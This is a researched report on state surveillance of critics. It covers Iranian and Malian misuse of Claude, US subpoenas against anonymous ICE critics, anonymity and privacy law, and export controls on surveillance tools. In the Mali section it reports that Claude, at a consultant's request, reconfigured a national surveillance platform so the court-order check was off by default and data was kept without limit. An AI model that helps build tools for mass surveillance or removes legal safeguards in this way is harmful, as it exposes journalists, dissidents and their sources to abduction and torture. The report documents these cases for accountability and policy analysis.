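Another Iranian actor, whom Anthropic's account does not tie to any agency, used Claude to help build spyware aimed at people inside Iran. Some of the web pages meant to deliver it posed as sources of tools for evading censorship, which would have attracted people with something to hide from the state. One component recorded what a victim typed while Telegram was open, which would reveal the owner of an anonymous channel as soon as they wrote a post.

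### What Iranian security forces do with names

Anthropic does not name the paramilitary bodies behind the two units, so the case cannot be tied to a particular agency's record. In March 2024 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the crackdown by Iran's security forces on the 2022 protests had involved crimes against humanity, including murder, torture and rape. It named the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij militia among the forces responsible.

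A year later the mission described how Iran enforced its compulsory headscarf rules with drones, facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer. Approved members of the public could use the app to report a car's number plate, and the registered owner got a warning by text message. A system that automatically reads plates and records nearby phones would do the same job without an informant.

The Iranian operations targeted ethnic minorities as well as dissidents, according to Bezhan in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*. Iran's minorities therefore have particular reason to worry about a file that records beliefs.

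### Mali's Lakana 360

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber built a nationwide surveillance platform. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE), the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, covers all three mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one per inhabitant, though many adults have two and small children have none.

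Anthropic writes that the platform "monitors" those 25 million SIM cards, while AFP's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) calls it "capable of monitoring" them. Anthropic reports that the platform is deployed, but AFP's wording is safer because Anthropic could see only the consultant's work with Claude, which would not show how many of the cards the platform covers on a given day.

The lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The call records show who phoned whom and when, and the texts and recordings show what people said.

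The platform also uses this material to recognise a voice when it turns up on another SIM card, so changing SIM cards no longer hides a caller. It infers secret meetings, keeps watch lists tied to particular places, and flags people who use encryption or a VPN. Anthropic does not say which kinds of encryption are covered, but a list that included everyone on WhatsApp would be too long to use.

Lakana 360 also matches people against the national biometric civil registry and other state registers. This links a phone number to a legal identity backed by biometric data, even when the phone's user bought the SIM card under a relative's name.

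Searching so many people at once makes errors likely. Suppose ANSE records an anonymous caller to a radio programme, and the voice software wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000. A search across 25 million SIM cards would return the caller and about 2,500 strangers. If officers instead compared the recording with 50 people who worked at one ministry, the chance of a false match would be only 0.5%. Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for the real system.

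### Dossiers without a warrant

When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes an intelligence dossier on it. The model, which Anthropic does not name, runs on local machines, as does the rest of the platform. One sentence in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude itself generated dossiers, but elsewhere Anthropic states that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the surveillance data. Any dossiers Claude wrote were therefore probably samples made during development.

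If the local model takes a minute to write each dossier, a single machine can produce about 1,400 a day. Covering every SIM card in Mali would take that machine about 47 years, so officers would still have to choose whom to target, but they would no longer need a strong reason to pick someone.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, and Anthropic says the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement. The dossier component at first included a warrant check. At the consultant's request, Claude reclassified the component as a national pipeline, with the check off by default and no limit on how long data is kept.

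A software check that asks for a court case number is a weak safeguard, since an officer could enter a false one. But it makes the officer claim to have a court order, and a judge or a later government could compare that claim with the court's files. Without the check, an officer can look up a rival, a journalist or a former spouse as easily as a suspected bomber. Because records are stored without limit, officers can also search back through years of a person's records once that person joins a protest, even if the person interested nobody before.

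### The record of Mali's intelligence service

Mali created ANSE by ordinance in October 2021, a few months after the army officers who rule the country consolidated their power in a second coup. The agency answers directly to the president. UN experts wrote in *Mali* (2025), a release from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), that its agents are largely immune from prosecution for what they do on duty and that it faces no robust oversight. The release came four months after the journalist and activist El Bachir Thiam disappeared.

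Hooded men suspected of being ANSE agents or gendarmes had seized Thiam in front of witnesses that May. He was a spokesman for a youth movement that wanted a return to constitutional order. His captors freed him on September 26, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Mali 2025*.

Other cases follow the same pattern. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2025) reports that men in civilian clothes abducted Daouda Magassa, a critic of the junta, in Bamako that February. Radio France Internationale reported six days later that ANSE was holding him. In March 2025, OHCHR published an appeal for three activists who, according to medical and other reports, had been tortured in ANSE detention. Human Rights Watch's *Mali Security Suspects Allegedly Tortured* (2021) had already reported similar allegations about the headquarters of ANSE's predecessor, the DGSE.

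Relatives are at risk too. Hooded men took Amadou Diarra in November 2024 and his 92-year-old father, who was receiving intravenous treatment, in October 2025. UN experts said they had information that this was a reprisal against the family of a spokesman for the jihadist group JNIM. According to OHCHR, they also found "a systematic character" in Mali's enforced disappearances.

The junta faces a dangerous insurgency. On April 25, 2026, JNIM and a separatist ally attacked six cities and killed many people, including the defence minister. Fighters change SIM cards, so the government has good reason to want to recognise their voices. But eight days after the attacks, armed men in hoods took the opposition lawyer Mountaga Tall from his home. Amnesty International's *Mali* (2026) does not identify the men but reports a pattern of abductions by ANSE agents.

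Nobody has publicly connected any of these cases to Lakana 360, and most of them happened before Anthropic's investigation. The captors also didn't need to uncover anyone's identity, because their targets had criticized or opposed the government openly. Tall had spent three years fighting the junta in open court, and the two journalists in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026) had appeared on television under their own names.

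The platform is more dangerous to the people around them, such as an army clerk who phones a journalist about a massacre. The journalist's number is easy to find, and call records link it to the clerk. Three members of an opposition party had been in prison since June 2023 for exposing military abuses, according to Human Rights Watch, so both people on such a call are at risk.

### What changes when the model is the engineer

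In Iran, the unit used Claude for both analysis and engineering. In Mali, a consultant used Claude in place of engineers to build the platform, and a different model now writes about the targets. The Iranian unit sent Claude 155,216 tweets to analyze, so Anthropic could count them and see which accounts the unit chose. Anthropic has no comparable view of Mali because the dossiers never pass through its computers. This is also why banning the consultant's account stopped further development but left the platform running.

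Building a platform for three phone networks takes a very capable model, but only until the software works. Summarising one number's calls and texts is easier, and a weaker model can do it indefinitely, though possibly with more mistakes. An invented detail in a dossier does more harm when the state agent reading it is legally protected from prosecution.

When language models replace engineers on a surveillance project, fewer people are left who might object to a missing warrant check, talk to a reporter or copy the files. Outsiders learned about Geedge's plans and I-Soon's products from leaked internal documents. Lakana 360 had one known developer, and the public learned of it only because the developer used a model whose provider was monitoring its use.

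Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits most of the Iranian cases, in which Iran targeted opponents, exiles and Israelis it had long pursued. It fits Mali less well, because although ANSE may still want the same few hundred opponents, a system built to reach them through 25 million SIM cards also collects everyone else's calls.

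## How do democratic governments identify anonymous critics, and what does the law allow?

In Mali, a consultant had a warrant check switched off so that officers could pull anyone's records. US immigration officials often need no warrant to ask a technology company who owns an account. Since early 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used that power to try to identify people whose accounts criticise Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), its agency for arresting and deporting immigrants, or report where ICE agents are.

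### Subpoenas to technology companies

In February 2026, The New York Times reported that DHS had sent hundreds of administrative subpoenas in the preceding months to companies including Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord (Frenkel and Isaac 2026). Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some, according to a chronology by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Tech employees told the Times that DHS had previously used such subpoenas sparingly, mainly to find people involved in serious crimes such as child trafficking.

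These demands are a small share of the subpoenas DHS issues. Wired found in a court filing that the department has issued more than 185,000 since January 2025, a figure repeated in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026). Even a thousand subpoenas about critics would be about 0.5% of that. Reddit received 21 DHS subpoenas in the second half of 2025, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. Three sought the owners of 11 accounts that had criticised ICE, and Reddit described most of the others as routine.

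DHS has relied on two statutes. One lets immigration officers demand records relevant to enforcing immigration law. The other, section 1509 of the customs code, is meant for investigations of imported goods and unpaid duties. DHS cited the customs law when it asked Meta who ran MontCo Community Watch, which posted about immigration agents in a Pennsylvania county. The demands mentioned no crime and no possible customs violation, according to *Doe v. DHS*, a case page by the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania. DHS has not published its legal reasoning for using customs law this way, and EFF has sued to get it.

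In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the same customs law to try to unmask @ALT_USCIS, a Twitter account that mocked the government's immigration policy. Twitter sued, and DHS withdrew the demand a day later. The department's inspector general then found that officials had used the power inconsistently and improperly, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that asked for a new investigation in 2026.

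The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can seek information about a critic within hours. In October 2025 a retired man near Philadelphia emailed a government lawyer about an Afghan asylum seeker and urged the lawyer to "apply principles of common sense and decency". About four hours later DHS subpoenaed Google for information about the man and his account, according to the ACLU's *Notice of Dismissal* (2026). Two and a half weeks later, two agents and a police officer questioned him at home about his opinions. He challenged the subpoena in February 2026, and DHS withdrew it within days.

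ICE denies that it is trying to suppress speech. A spokesperson told Newsweek that "ICE investigates all credible threats towards its employees, officers and families" (Robinson 2026, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*). Officials argue that publishing an agent's name or address puts the agent's family in danger, though this does not explain the email about the asylum seeker. The concern became more pressing in January 2026, after an ICE officer killed Renee Good, a protester in Minneapolis, and people online tried to identify him.

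### Withdrawals and silence

EFF's list of publicly known demands to technology companies since 2025 has 15 entries. The government withdrew the demands in ten, companies handed over data in three, Google objected in one, and one was before a court. The list probably makes resistance look more successful than it is, because a demand usually becomes public only when a user goes to court or a company reports it. Demands that companies quietly obeyed are mostly missing.

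A withdrawal also ends the case before a judge can rule on whether the demand was legal, which leaves DHS free to send another under the same statute. When the man near Philadelphia dropped his case, he noted that nobody had told him whether other demands were outstanding.

In February 2026 DHS asked Google for the name, location data and online activity of a Canadian who had criticised the killings in Minneapolis and had not entered the United States since 2015. He sued in May. According to ACLU of Northern California's *John Doe v. Markwayne Mullin* (2026), he is asking the court to rule that the government cannot use customs powers to identify critics at all, as well as to cancel this demand.

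The outcome for a user depends heavily on which company holds the data. In September 2025, Meta told ICE that the agency lacked legal authority to ask about MontCo Community Watch. EFF learned from government records that Meta then told the account's owner it would comply anyway unless the owner went to court within ten days. In April 2026, DHS used the customs law to seek records on journalists who had covered a protest at a Minnesota church. Google objected four days after the date of its summons, while T-Mobile handed over its data the same day. According to POGO, T-Mobile's data covered six months and more than 10,000 of Georgia Fort's calls and texts. A federal judge had already refused search warrants for this information because the government had not shown probable cause.

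Platforms hold little identifying information about some accounts. Reddit does not require a name or even an email address, according to *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026). Investigators may therefore get only IP addresses.

### The move to grand juries

When users began to win, prosecutors switched to grand jury subpoenas. A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges. Prosecutors usually write its subpoenas, and no judge sees them unless somebody objects. Objecting is hard: Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026) reports that Bonnie Greenberg, a federal prosecutor for 37 years, recalled only one attempt to quash such a subpoena, and it failed.

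The best-documented case concerns a Reddit user who commented on a post about an immigration officer in Minnesota. In March 2026, Reddit told the user about a customs summons seeking their identity. When the user's lawyers challenged the summons, the government withdrew it and within days obtained a grand jury subpoena for the same information and more. In June, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington refused to quash the subpoena, according to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026). The user's appeal is now under seal before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes the brief that EFF, the ACLU and trade groups filed supporting the user.

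In November the ACLU sued on behalf of four more users. It alleges that Washington prosecutors have sent at least 35 subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta in a single inquiry, "Investigation 18", and that the real number is probably much higher. ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) describes the suit as the first such challenge to take place in public. The government has until December 14 to reply, and Judge Boasberg will hear arguments on January 6, 2027, on whether to pause the investigation.

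Companies can still affect the outcome at this stage by objecting. Whittaker reports that Reddit objected to four grand jury subpoenas about ICE-related posts in the first half of 2026, and that prosecutors withdrew them or let them drop.

Judges have so far been more willing to limit what agents do after identifying a critic than to stop them from identifying one. In January 2026 David Streever, of Rochester, New York, emailed ICE's acting director and compared him to a Nazi. NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026) reports that agents looked for him at home, at an airport and at a hotel, and left a notice warning that he might be breaking federal law. In September a judge ruled that the threats had probably violated his First Amendment right to free speech and barred the government from repeating them.

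### What software does the watching

ICE also buys tools that search social media directly. In September 2025 it signed a $5.7 million contract for software from Zignal Labs, which advertises that it analyses more than eight billion posts a day. It has also bought Tangles, which builds profiles of people from social media and other open sources, and SocialNet, which looks for one person's accounts across more than 200 websites. In planning documents from October 2025, ICE proposed hiring nearly 30 contractors to search posts around the clock for leads, and asked vendors how they would use AI.

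Tools like SocialNet can help link an anonymous account to a person, because a username on one site may lead to a real name on another. Most public information about what these tools can do comes from contracts and sales material, which contain little information about how often the tools identify the right person.

ICE uses a language model to summarise and translate tips from the public, according to DHS's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026. This is ranking work, like much of what the Chinese contractors did. No public document shows DHS using a model to identify an anonymous critic from their posts.

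The subpoenas are weak evidence that ICE was not routinely using language model agents to identify critics. By April 2026, ICE had spent more than a month trying to identify the Reddit user, according to The Intercept (2026). Trying such an agent, like the one Lermen and colleagues built, would have cost a few dollars. But the user may have revealed too little for it to work, or investigators may have wanted Reddit's records because a court would trust them more than a model's guess.

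### Visa holders and student protesters

The State Department can often learn who owns a pseudonymous account by asking visa applicants. Since 2019 most applicants have had to list the usernames they used on major platforms in the previous five years, and anyone who leaves one out risks a finding of fraud. In June 2025 the department also told student and exchange applicants to set their profiles to public. Consular officers can therefore read an applicant's posts without having to work out who wrote them.

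In March 2025 the US State Department began "Catch and Revoke", a campaign to cancel the visas of students it considered supporters of Hamas. Axios reported that the campaign would use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, but did not establish that the software was a language model.

The fullest account of how officials picked their targets came from a trial in Boston that July. Peter Hatch, an ICE intelligence official, testified that a team of human analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people and written reports on between 100 and 200 of them. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a private, anonymously run website that publishes files on critics of Israel. Rümeysa Öztürk, the best-known student ICE detained, had co-written an article in her university's newspaper under her own name.

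Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the campaign violated the First Amendment. He found that officials had set out to frighten noncitizens into silence, and held that people lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. The remedy he ordered in January 2026 covered members of the academic associations that had sued.

### Britain and Germany

Since 2019, British police have needed approval from an independent office for most requests for communications data. The office checks whether each request is necessary and proportionate. But officers have other ways to find out who talks to the press. In December 2024, a British tribunal ruled that Northern Ireland's police had unlawfully ordered surveillance of two journalists, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, to find the source of a leaked document.

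Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that police may get subscriber data only when they suspect a particular crime or a concrete danger. That limit offers critics limited protection, because insulting someone is a crime in Germany and insulting a politician can bring up to three years in prison. In 2021, police in Hamburg searched a flat at six in the morning over a tweet that called the city's interior minister a "Pimmel", roughly a "dick". A court later ruled the search disproportionate. In the United States, a similar tweet about an official would not be a crime.

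Democracies also misuse surveillance software. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used by the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. In both kinds of state, they found the same features that help governments repress people, including gaps in regulation and officials who ignored the rules for human oversight. They had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. They chose systems with enough public documentation to study, so the comparison can't show how common these failures are.

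### The American right to speak anonymously

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the fine and held that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to stay anonymous.

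The ruling stops a state from making speakers sign their work. It doesn't stop an official from recognising the author's typewriter.

Later courts had to decide when someone could force a website or internet provider to reveal a user. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court dealt with a software company that wanted the names of people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. It set out five steps. If a Kestrian water company sued Winter Pier for defamation in New Jersey, the company would have to:

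- try to notify Marta, for example with a comment on her blog, and give her time to respond;
- quote the exact statements it objects to;
- show that they would amount to defamation if its account is true;
- produce evidence for each part of the claim;
- persuade the judge that its need for her name outweighs her right to anonymity.

Delaware's supreme court simplified the test for unmasking anonymous speakers in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), when a town councilman sued over anonymous comments about him. The court kept the requirement to notify the speaker and required enough evidence for the case to reach a trial, but it dropped the separate step of balancing the speaker's anonymity against the plaintiff's need for the name. The councilman lost because readers would have taken the comments as opinion. Critics of the balancing step think it lets a judge's view of the speaker influence the decision.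 Its defenders reply that some plaintiffs with a decent case want the name mainly for revenge, and that only balancing stops them.

Courts developed these tests in private lawsuits, and prosecutors face a much easier one. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to excuse reporters from testifying about their sources to a grand jury, but left room for challenges to bad-faith investigations. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit relied on *Branzburg* when it ordered Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, to identify eight anonymous reviewers for a fraud investigation. The reviewers were possible witnesses, and nobody had shown that the investigation was in bad faith. That ruling does not bind the D.C. Circuit, but it explains why the ACLU calls Investigation 18 a "bad-faith fishing expedition".

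### Public posts and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but US courts have generally held that looking at something a person has made public is not a search. A police officer can therefore read a public blog without a warrant, just as they can read a poster.

Courts long took a similar view of records that people give to companies. In 2018 the Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States*, ruling that police need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records from the phone company. Government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* does not apply when an agency buys data on the open market. Federal law bars phone and internet companies from selling customer records to the government, but a data broker that collected the same facts from apps can usually sell them.

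In 2023, DHS's inspector general found that ICE and two other DHS agencies had broken the department's privacy rules when they bought phone location data. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

*Carpenter* offers one argument against unmasking people from public posts. The court reasoned that a long record of someone's movements reveals far more than any single sighting, and Marta's 600 posts likewise reveal something no single post does. The government's answer is that she chose to publish each post, whereas nobody chooses to send location records to a phone company. US courts have not settled whether combining public facts can be a search, so police who link accounts to names today can plausibly say they need nobody's permission.

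### What linkage takes away

If DHS wants Marta's name from an American platform, it must send a demand that cites a statute. The company's staff read it and may object, as Meta's and Reddit's did. The company may also tell Marta and give her about ten days to find a lawyer. A judge may then rule on the demand. If DHS withdraws it before a ruling, it can still appear in the company's next transparency report. Each of these protections has failed in some cases, but together they have stopped many of the known attempts.

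If an officer gives Marta's posts to a language model instead, nobody receives a demand. The posts are public, so no company can object, and nobody has a reason to warn her. *Dendrite* begins with notice to the speaker, which nobody has a duty to give here. Even if she later suspects what happened, US courts usually require people to show that surveillance affected them before they can challenge it, and the proof is on the officer's computer. The public knows about the subpoenas largely from users and companies that received written demands or notices. A government that replaced subpoenas with language models would therefore appear to have stopped unmasking people.

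Companies are not always independent enough to protect their users. In April 2026 a federal judge found that the Justice Department and DHS had probably coerced Apple and Facebook into removing tools that people used to share reports of ICE activity, according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026). Officials who can make a company delete an app may also be able to persuade it not to fight a subpoena. Grand jury secrecy also makes the protection a company can give its users much weaker. But even when a company gives in, a journalist or a court can later ask about its decision.

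The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars US federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, however the agency identified them. Congress passed it after learning of the FBI's secret files on activists. Common Dreams reports that a lawsuit now invokes the Act against DHS over alleged dossiers on people who observe or criticise immigration enforcement. The Act exempts records within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity. It also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not cover a foreign student or the Canadian whose data DHS wanted from Google.

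### European Union rules

European law restricts what police do with personal data even when the data is public. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, which has applied since 2018, police need a basis in law for using anyone's personal data, and the use must be necessary for their work. They may use information that reveals political opinions only when strictly necessary, with safeguards, and only if a law allows it, someone's life or vital interests are at stake, or the person has "manifestly" made the information public.

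That last condition is hard to apply to a pseudonymous blog. Marta has plainly made Winter Pier's opinions public, but not the fact that they are hers, which is what the police want to find out. A court could reasonably hold that the condition covers reading the blog but not working out who writes it. A police lawyer would answer that a national law authorises the investigation anyway.

The directive also forbids seriously harmful decisions based only on automated processing, unless a law permits them and the person affected can get a human to intervene. An officer might formally satisfy that rule by glancing at a model's answer and signing a form. Police must normally tell people that they hold data on them, but may delay or withhold this notice to protect an investigation.

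The EU's AI Act has banned several kinds of surveillance since February 2025. Nobody may build a face recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or use biometric data such as faces to infer people's political opinions. Police may not use profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and they may use live face recognition in public places only for a short list of purposes.

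None of these bans mentions matching an anonymous text to its author. The Act defines biometric data to include "behavioural characteristics", and a lawyer could argue that writing style is one. That argument would not apply to Marta's tram and puppet festival, which are facts about her life. Police software that profiles people during a criminal investigation can fall into the Act's "high-risk" category. Duties for that category include keeping logs and ensuring human oversight, but they take effect later than the bans.

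Neither law covers national security. The Law Enforcement Directive doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that ran the same agent on the same blog would be bound only by its own country's law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Threats

Some anonymous posters do threaten people, and police need to be able to find them. In September 2025 a gunman fired at an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. Federal officials said he had looked up apps that track ICE agents. An agency would be failing its staff if it ignored threats after an attack like that.

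US law separates threats from angry talk by what the words mean and what the speaker knew. In 1969 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Robert Watts, who had said that if the army gave him a rifle, the first person he wanted in his sights was the president. The Court called this political exaggeration. Since 2023, prosecutors have had to show that a speaker at least ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. The speech in cases where the government has tried to unmask people varies widely in how close it comes to meeting that standard.

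| What the person wrote | Who received the demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An email asking a government lawyer for "common sense and decency" | Google | DHS withdrew it |
| A blog post about a politician: "He's a slimy political animal. Let's put him down." | WordPress | Prosecutors withdrew it |
| "Burn ICE to the ground. Burn DHS to the ground. Salt the earth." | Bluesky | A lawsuit is pending |
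| A sarcastic remark about donating to the officer who shot Good, with an address | X | DHS withdrew its summons, and a grand jury subpoena followed |

The government clearly should not have investigated the email. The blog case is older and apparently began when a US Capitol Police search program flagged the post, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia. Taken alone, the sentence could alarm a reasonable reader, but the rest of the blog made clear that it was political commentary. A language model that read the whole blog might have done better than the search program. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) quotes the Bluesky post, which is aimed at two agencies and names no person, time or plan.

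The post giving an officer's home address is the hardest case. Federal law makes it a crime to publish such an address in order to threaten or intimidate the officer or to help someone attack them, so the case depends on intent. The user's lawyer says his client found the address elsewhere on social media and meant no violence. Investigators can reply that they can't judge intent without knowing who wrote the post, since an armed neighbour with a grudge is more worrying than a student a thousand miles away.

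This is the best argument for unmasking first and deciding later, but it applies to almost any angry post, because any author might turn out to be dangerous. *Dendrite* reverses the order, and a rule for police could do the same. Police would have to show a judge the particular post and name the crime it may amount to before looking for the author. Of the four cases, probably only the one involving the address would satisfy the judge. The delay would be short, and in an emergency police could still use the disclosure rule that Saudi police used with Twitter.

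The rule would protect critics only if it covered every method of identifying them. If it covered only subpoenas, it would push investigators towards linkage, which the other checks don't cover. The rule could still allow linkage, which may be the only way to find someone who makes threats on a platform that ignores foreign police. But a judge would have to approve identifying the owner of each account, which alone would prevent a search of 100,000 accounts.

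Such a rule would be harder to enforce for linkage than for subpoenas, because the only record of a search might be in the agency's own logs. An inspector would need access to those logs, and officers would need to confirm any name with new evidence before visiting that person.

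## Do export controls on surveillance technology reach language models?

Requiring a judge's approval protects critics only from police who answer to judges. The security service of Kestria, the fictional state hunting the blogger Winter Pier, does not answer to them. But if the service buys its software abroad, the seller's government can forbid the sale or attach conditions to it, usually through export controls. These laws require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country.

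Governments wrote export controls for weapons and for dual-use items, which have both military and civilian uses. They turned their attention to surveillance technology after the Arab uprisings of 2011. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the change to reports that Western companies had supplied monitoring tools to governments accused of serious human rights violations.

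### How export controls work

Most controls start from a list that describes items by their technical features. Suppose a company in Lindhaven wants to sell Kestria a machine that records phone calls across a city. If the machine matches an entry on the list, the company must apply for a licence and tell its government what the machine does, who is buying it, who will use it and why. Officials can approve or refuse the sale, or limit how the buyer uses the machine.

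Governments also keep end-user lists, which name customers that exporters can't supply without a licence, even with ordinary goods such as laptops. A catch-all clause covers items that aren't on a control list but might serve a forbidden purpose, such as repression. It takes effect when the government tells an exporter to apply for a licence, or when an exporter learns of the risk and reports it.

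Sanctions, which are separate from export controls, can ban nearly all dealings with a country, company or person, including payments and services such as chatbot subscriptions.

### The Wassenaar list

The main international export control list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia and almost all EU members, but not China or Israel. Members write the list into their own laws and make their own licensing decisions. At least 22 other states, including Israel and Singapore, use either this list or the EU's version of it. Since 2012, members have added five kinds of surveillance tool to the list.

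| Added | Item | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mobile interception equipment | Devices that track or record phones, for example by setting up a fake Wi-Fi hotspot |
| 2013 | Intrusion software systems | Tools that create, deliver or control spyware |
| 2013 | Network surveillance systems | Equipment that searches internet traffic for particular people and maps their contacts |
| 2019 | Monitoring software | Police software that analyses data from phone and internet companies |
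| 2019 | Forensic tools | Systems that get past a device's lock and extract its data |

A product needs a licence under an entry only if it meets all of that entry's technical conditions. The network surveillance entry covers only systems that work on a network the size of a national backbone, extract and index the content of the traffic, search it by details such as a name or email address, and map people's relationships. The monitoring software entry covers only software that works on data obtained from a communications company. A program that reads Winter Pier's public posts and works out who wrote them matches neither entry.

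Bromley and Maletta suspect that many existing forensic tools also fall short of the technical standard in the list. At least 15 companies in the EU make such tools, yet EU governments reported one licence for them in 2021 and one application in 2022.

Adding an entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists requires the agreement of all 42 members, which has become harder to get since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Less contentious work continues, and at their December 2025 meeting the members updated the guidance on how companies should check their own exports.

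### The EU's rule for unlisted tools

Regulation 2021/821 makes the Wassenaar list binding across the EU and adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data on computer and phone systems, whether they gather that data or only analyse it. Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for such an unlisted item if its government warns that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a risk itself must report it. The preamble distinguishes cyber-surveillance items from purely commercial ones used for purposes such as billing or marketing.

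Under the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines on Article 5, a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is covert if the people affected can't be expected to notice it. SIPRI suggests that facial recognition might qualify.

It is less clear whether export controls would cover software that profiles people from public posts. Marta Velk, who writes as Winter Pier, can't tell that a program is reading her blog to find her name, so the analysis seems covert. But Bromley and Maletta classify social media analytics as overt surveillance. The European Parliament and campaign groups have asked for controls on some overt tools, but most governments have resisted because they fear disrupting legitimate trade.

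Governments have hardly used Article 5. By October 2024, only five member states had chosen to require a licence whenever an exporter has grounds to suspect misuse. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no case in which a government had ordered a company to apply for a licence or a company had notified a government of possible misuse.

The ordinary control list leads to more licensing decisions. For 2022, the 14 member states that supplied data reported 288 licence applications for surveillance tools, three-quarters of them for mobile interception equipment. EU governments refused 37 licences that year.

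The EU can now control exports without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar. Its 2025 list included items that EU governments had endorsed but the international groups could not agree on, according to the University of Liège (2025). Member states can also add their own items, and Spain's list covers surveillance and interception systems (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). The latest EU update, which took effect on November 20, 2026, covers chipmaking, materials, aerospace and information security but adds no new category of surveillance tool, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the trade software company AEB.

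### American rules

US export controls cover American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products with American content. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and agencies that exporters may not supply without a licence, and since 2019 it has included the police in Xinjiang. Since 2020, officials have been able to consider human rights when reviewing a licence application for any item, but this review happens only if the exporter needs a licence.

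Since 2021, US export rules have required Americans to get a licence to support military intelligence agencies in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, even if they supply no controlled item. In July 2024, the Commerce Department proposed new limits on dealings with foreign police and other security services in countries such as China. It also proposed controls on facial recognition systems made for mass surveillance and scanning crowds. The Biden administration left office without finalising either proposal.

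The United States briefly had a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to send the most powerful models' weights to most countries. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except those whose weights were public. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

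That rule was meant to keep rivals from getting the strongest models, and it would have done little about the surveillance in the disclosed cases. The Chinese and Iranian officers used models hosted on the providers' servers or, by their own account, open-weight models.

### A vendor's finished platform

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform. The company believes the work was done by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The platform profiled social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, and its customers were probably Arabic-speaking and based in the Gulf.

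None of the platform's work required anyone's legal name. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time, and Claude returned each poster's likely location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding. The platform also sorted people in the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government, and produced formal Arabic briefings that broke down public sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives.

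The same operator was building a stock of more than 255 fake accounts. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a leaked S2T brochure in which such accounts would join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and copy the member lists, with phishing and hacking to follow. Anthropic caught the new platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had taken these later steps against real targets.

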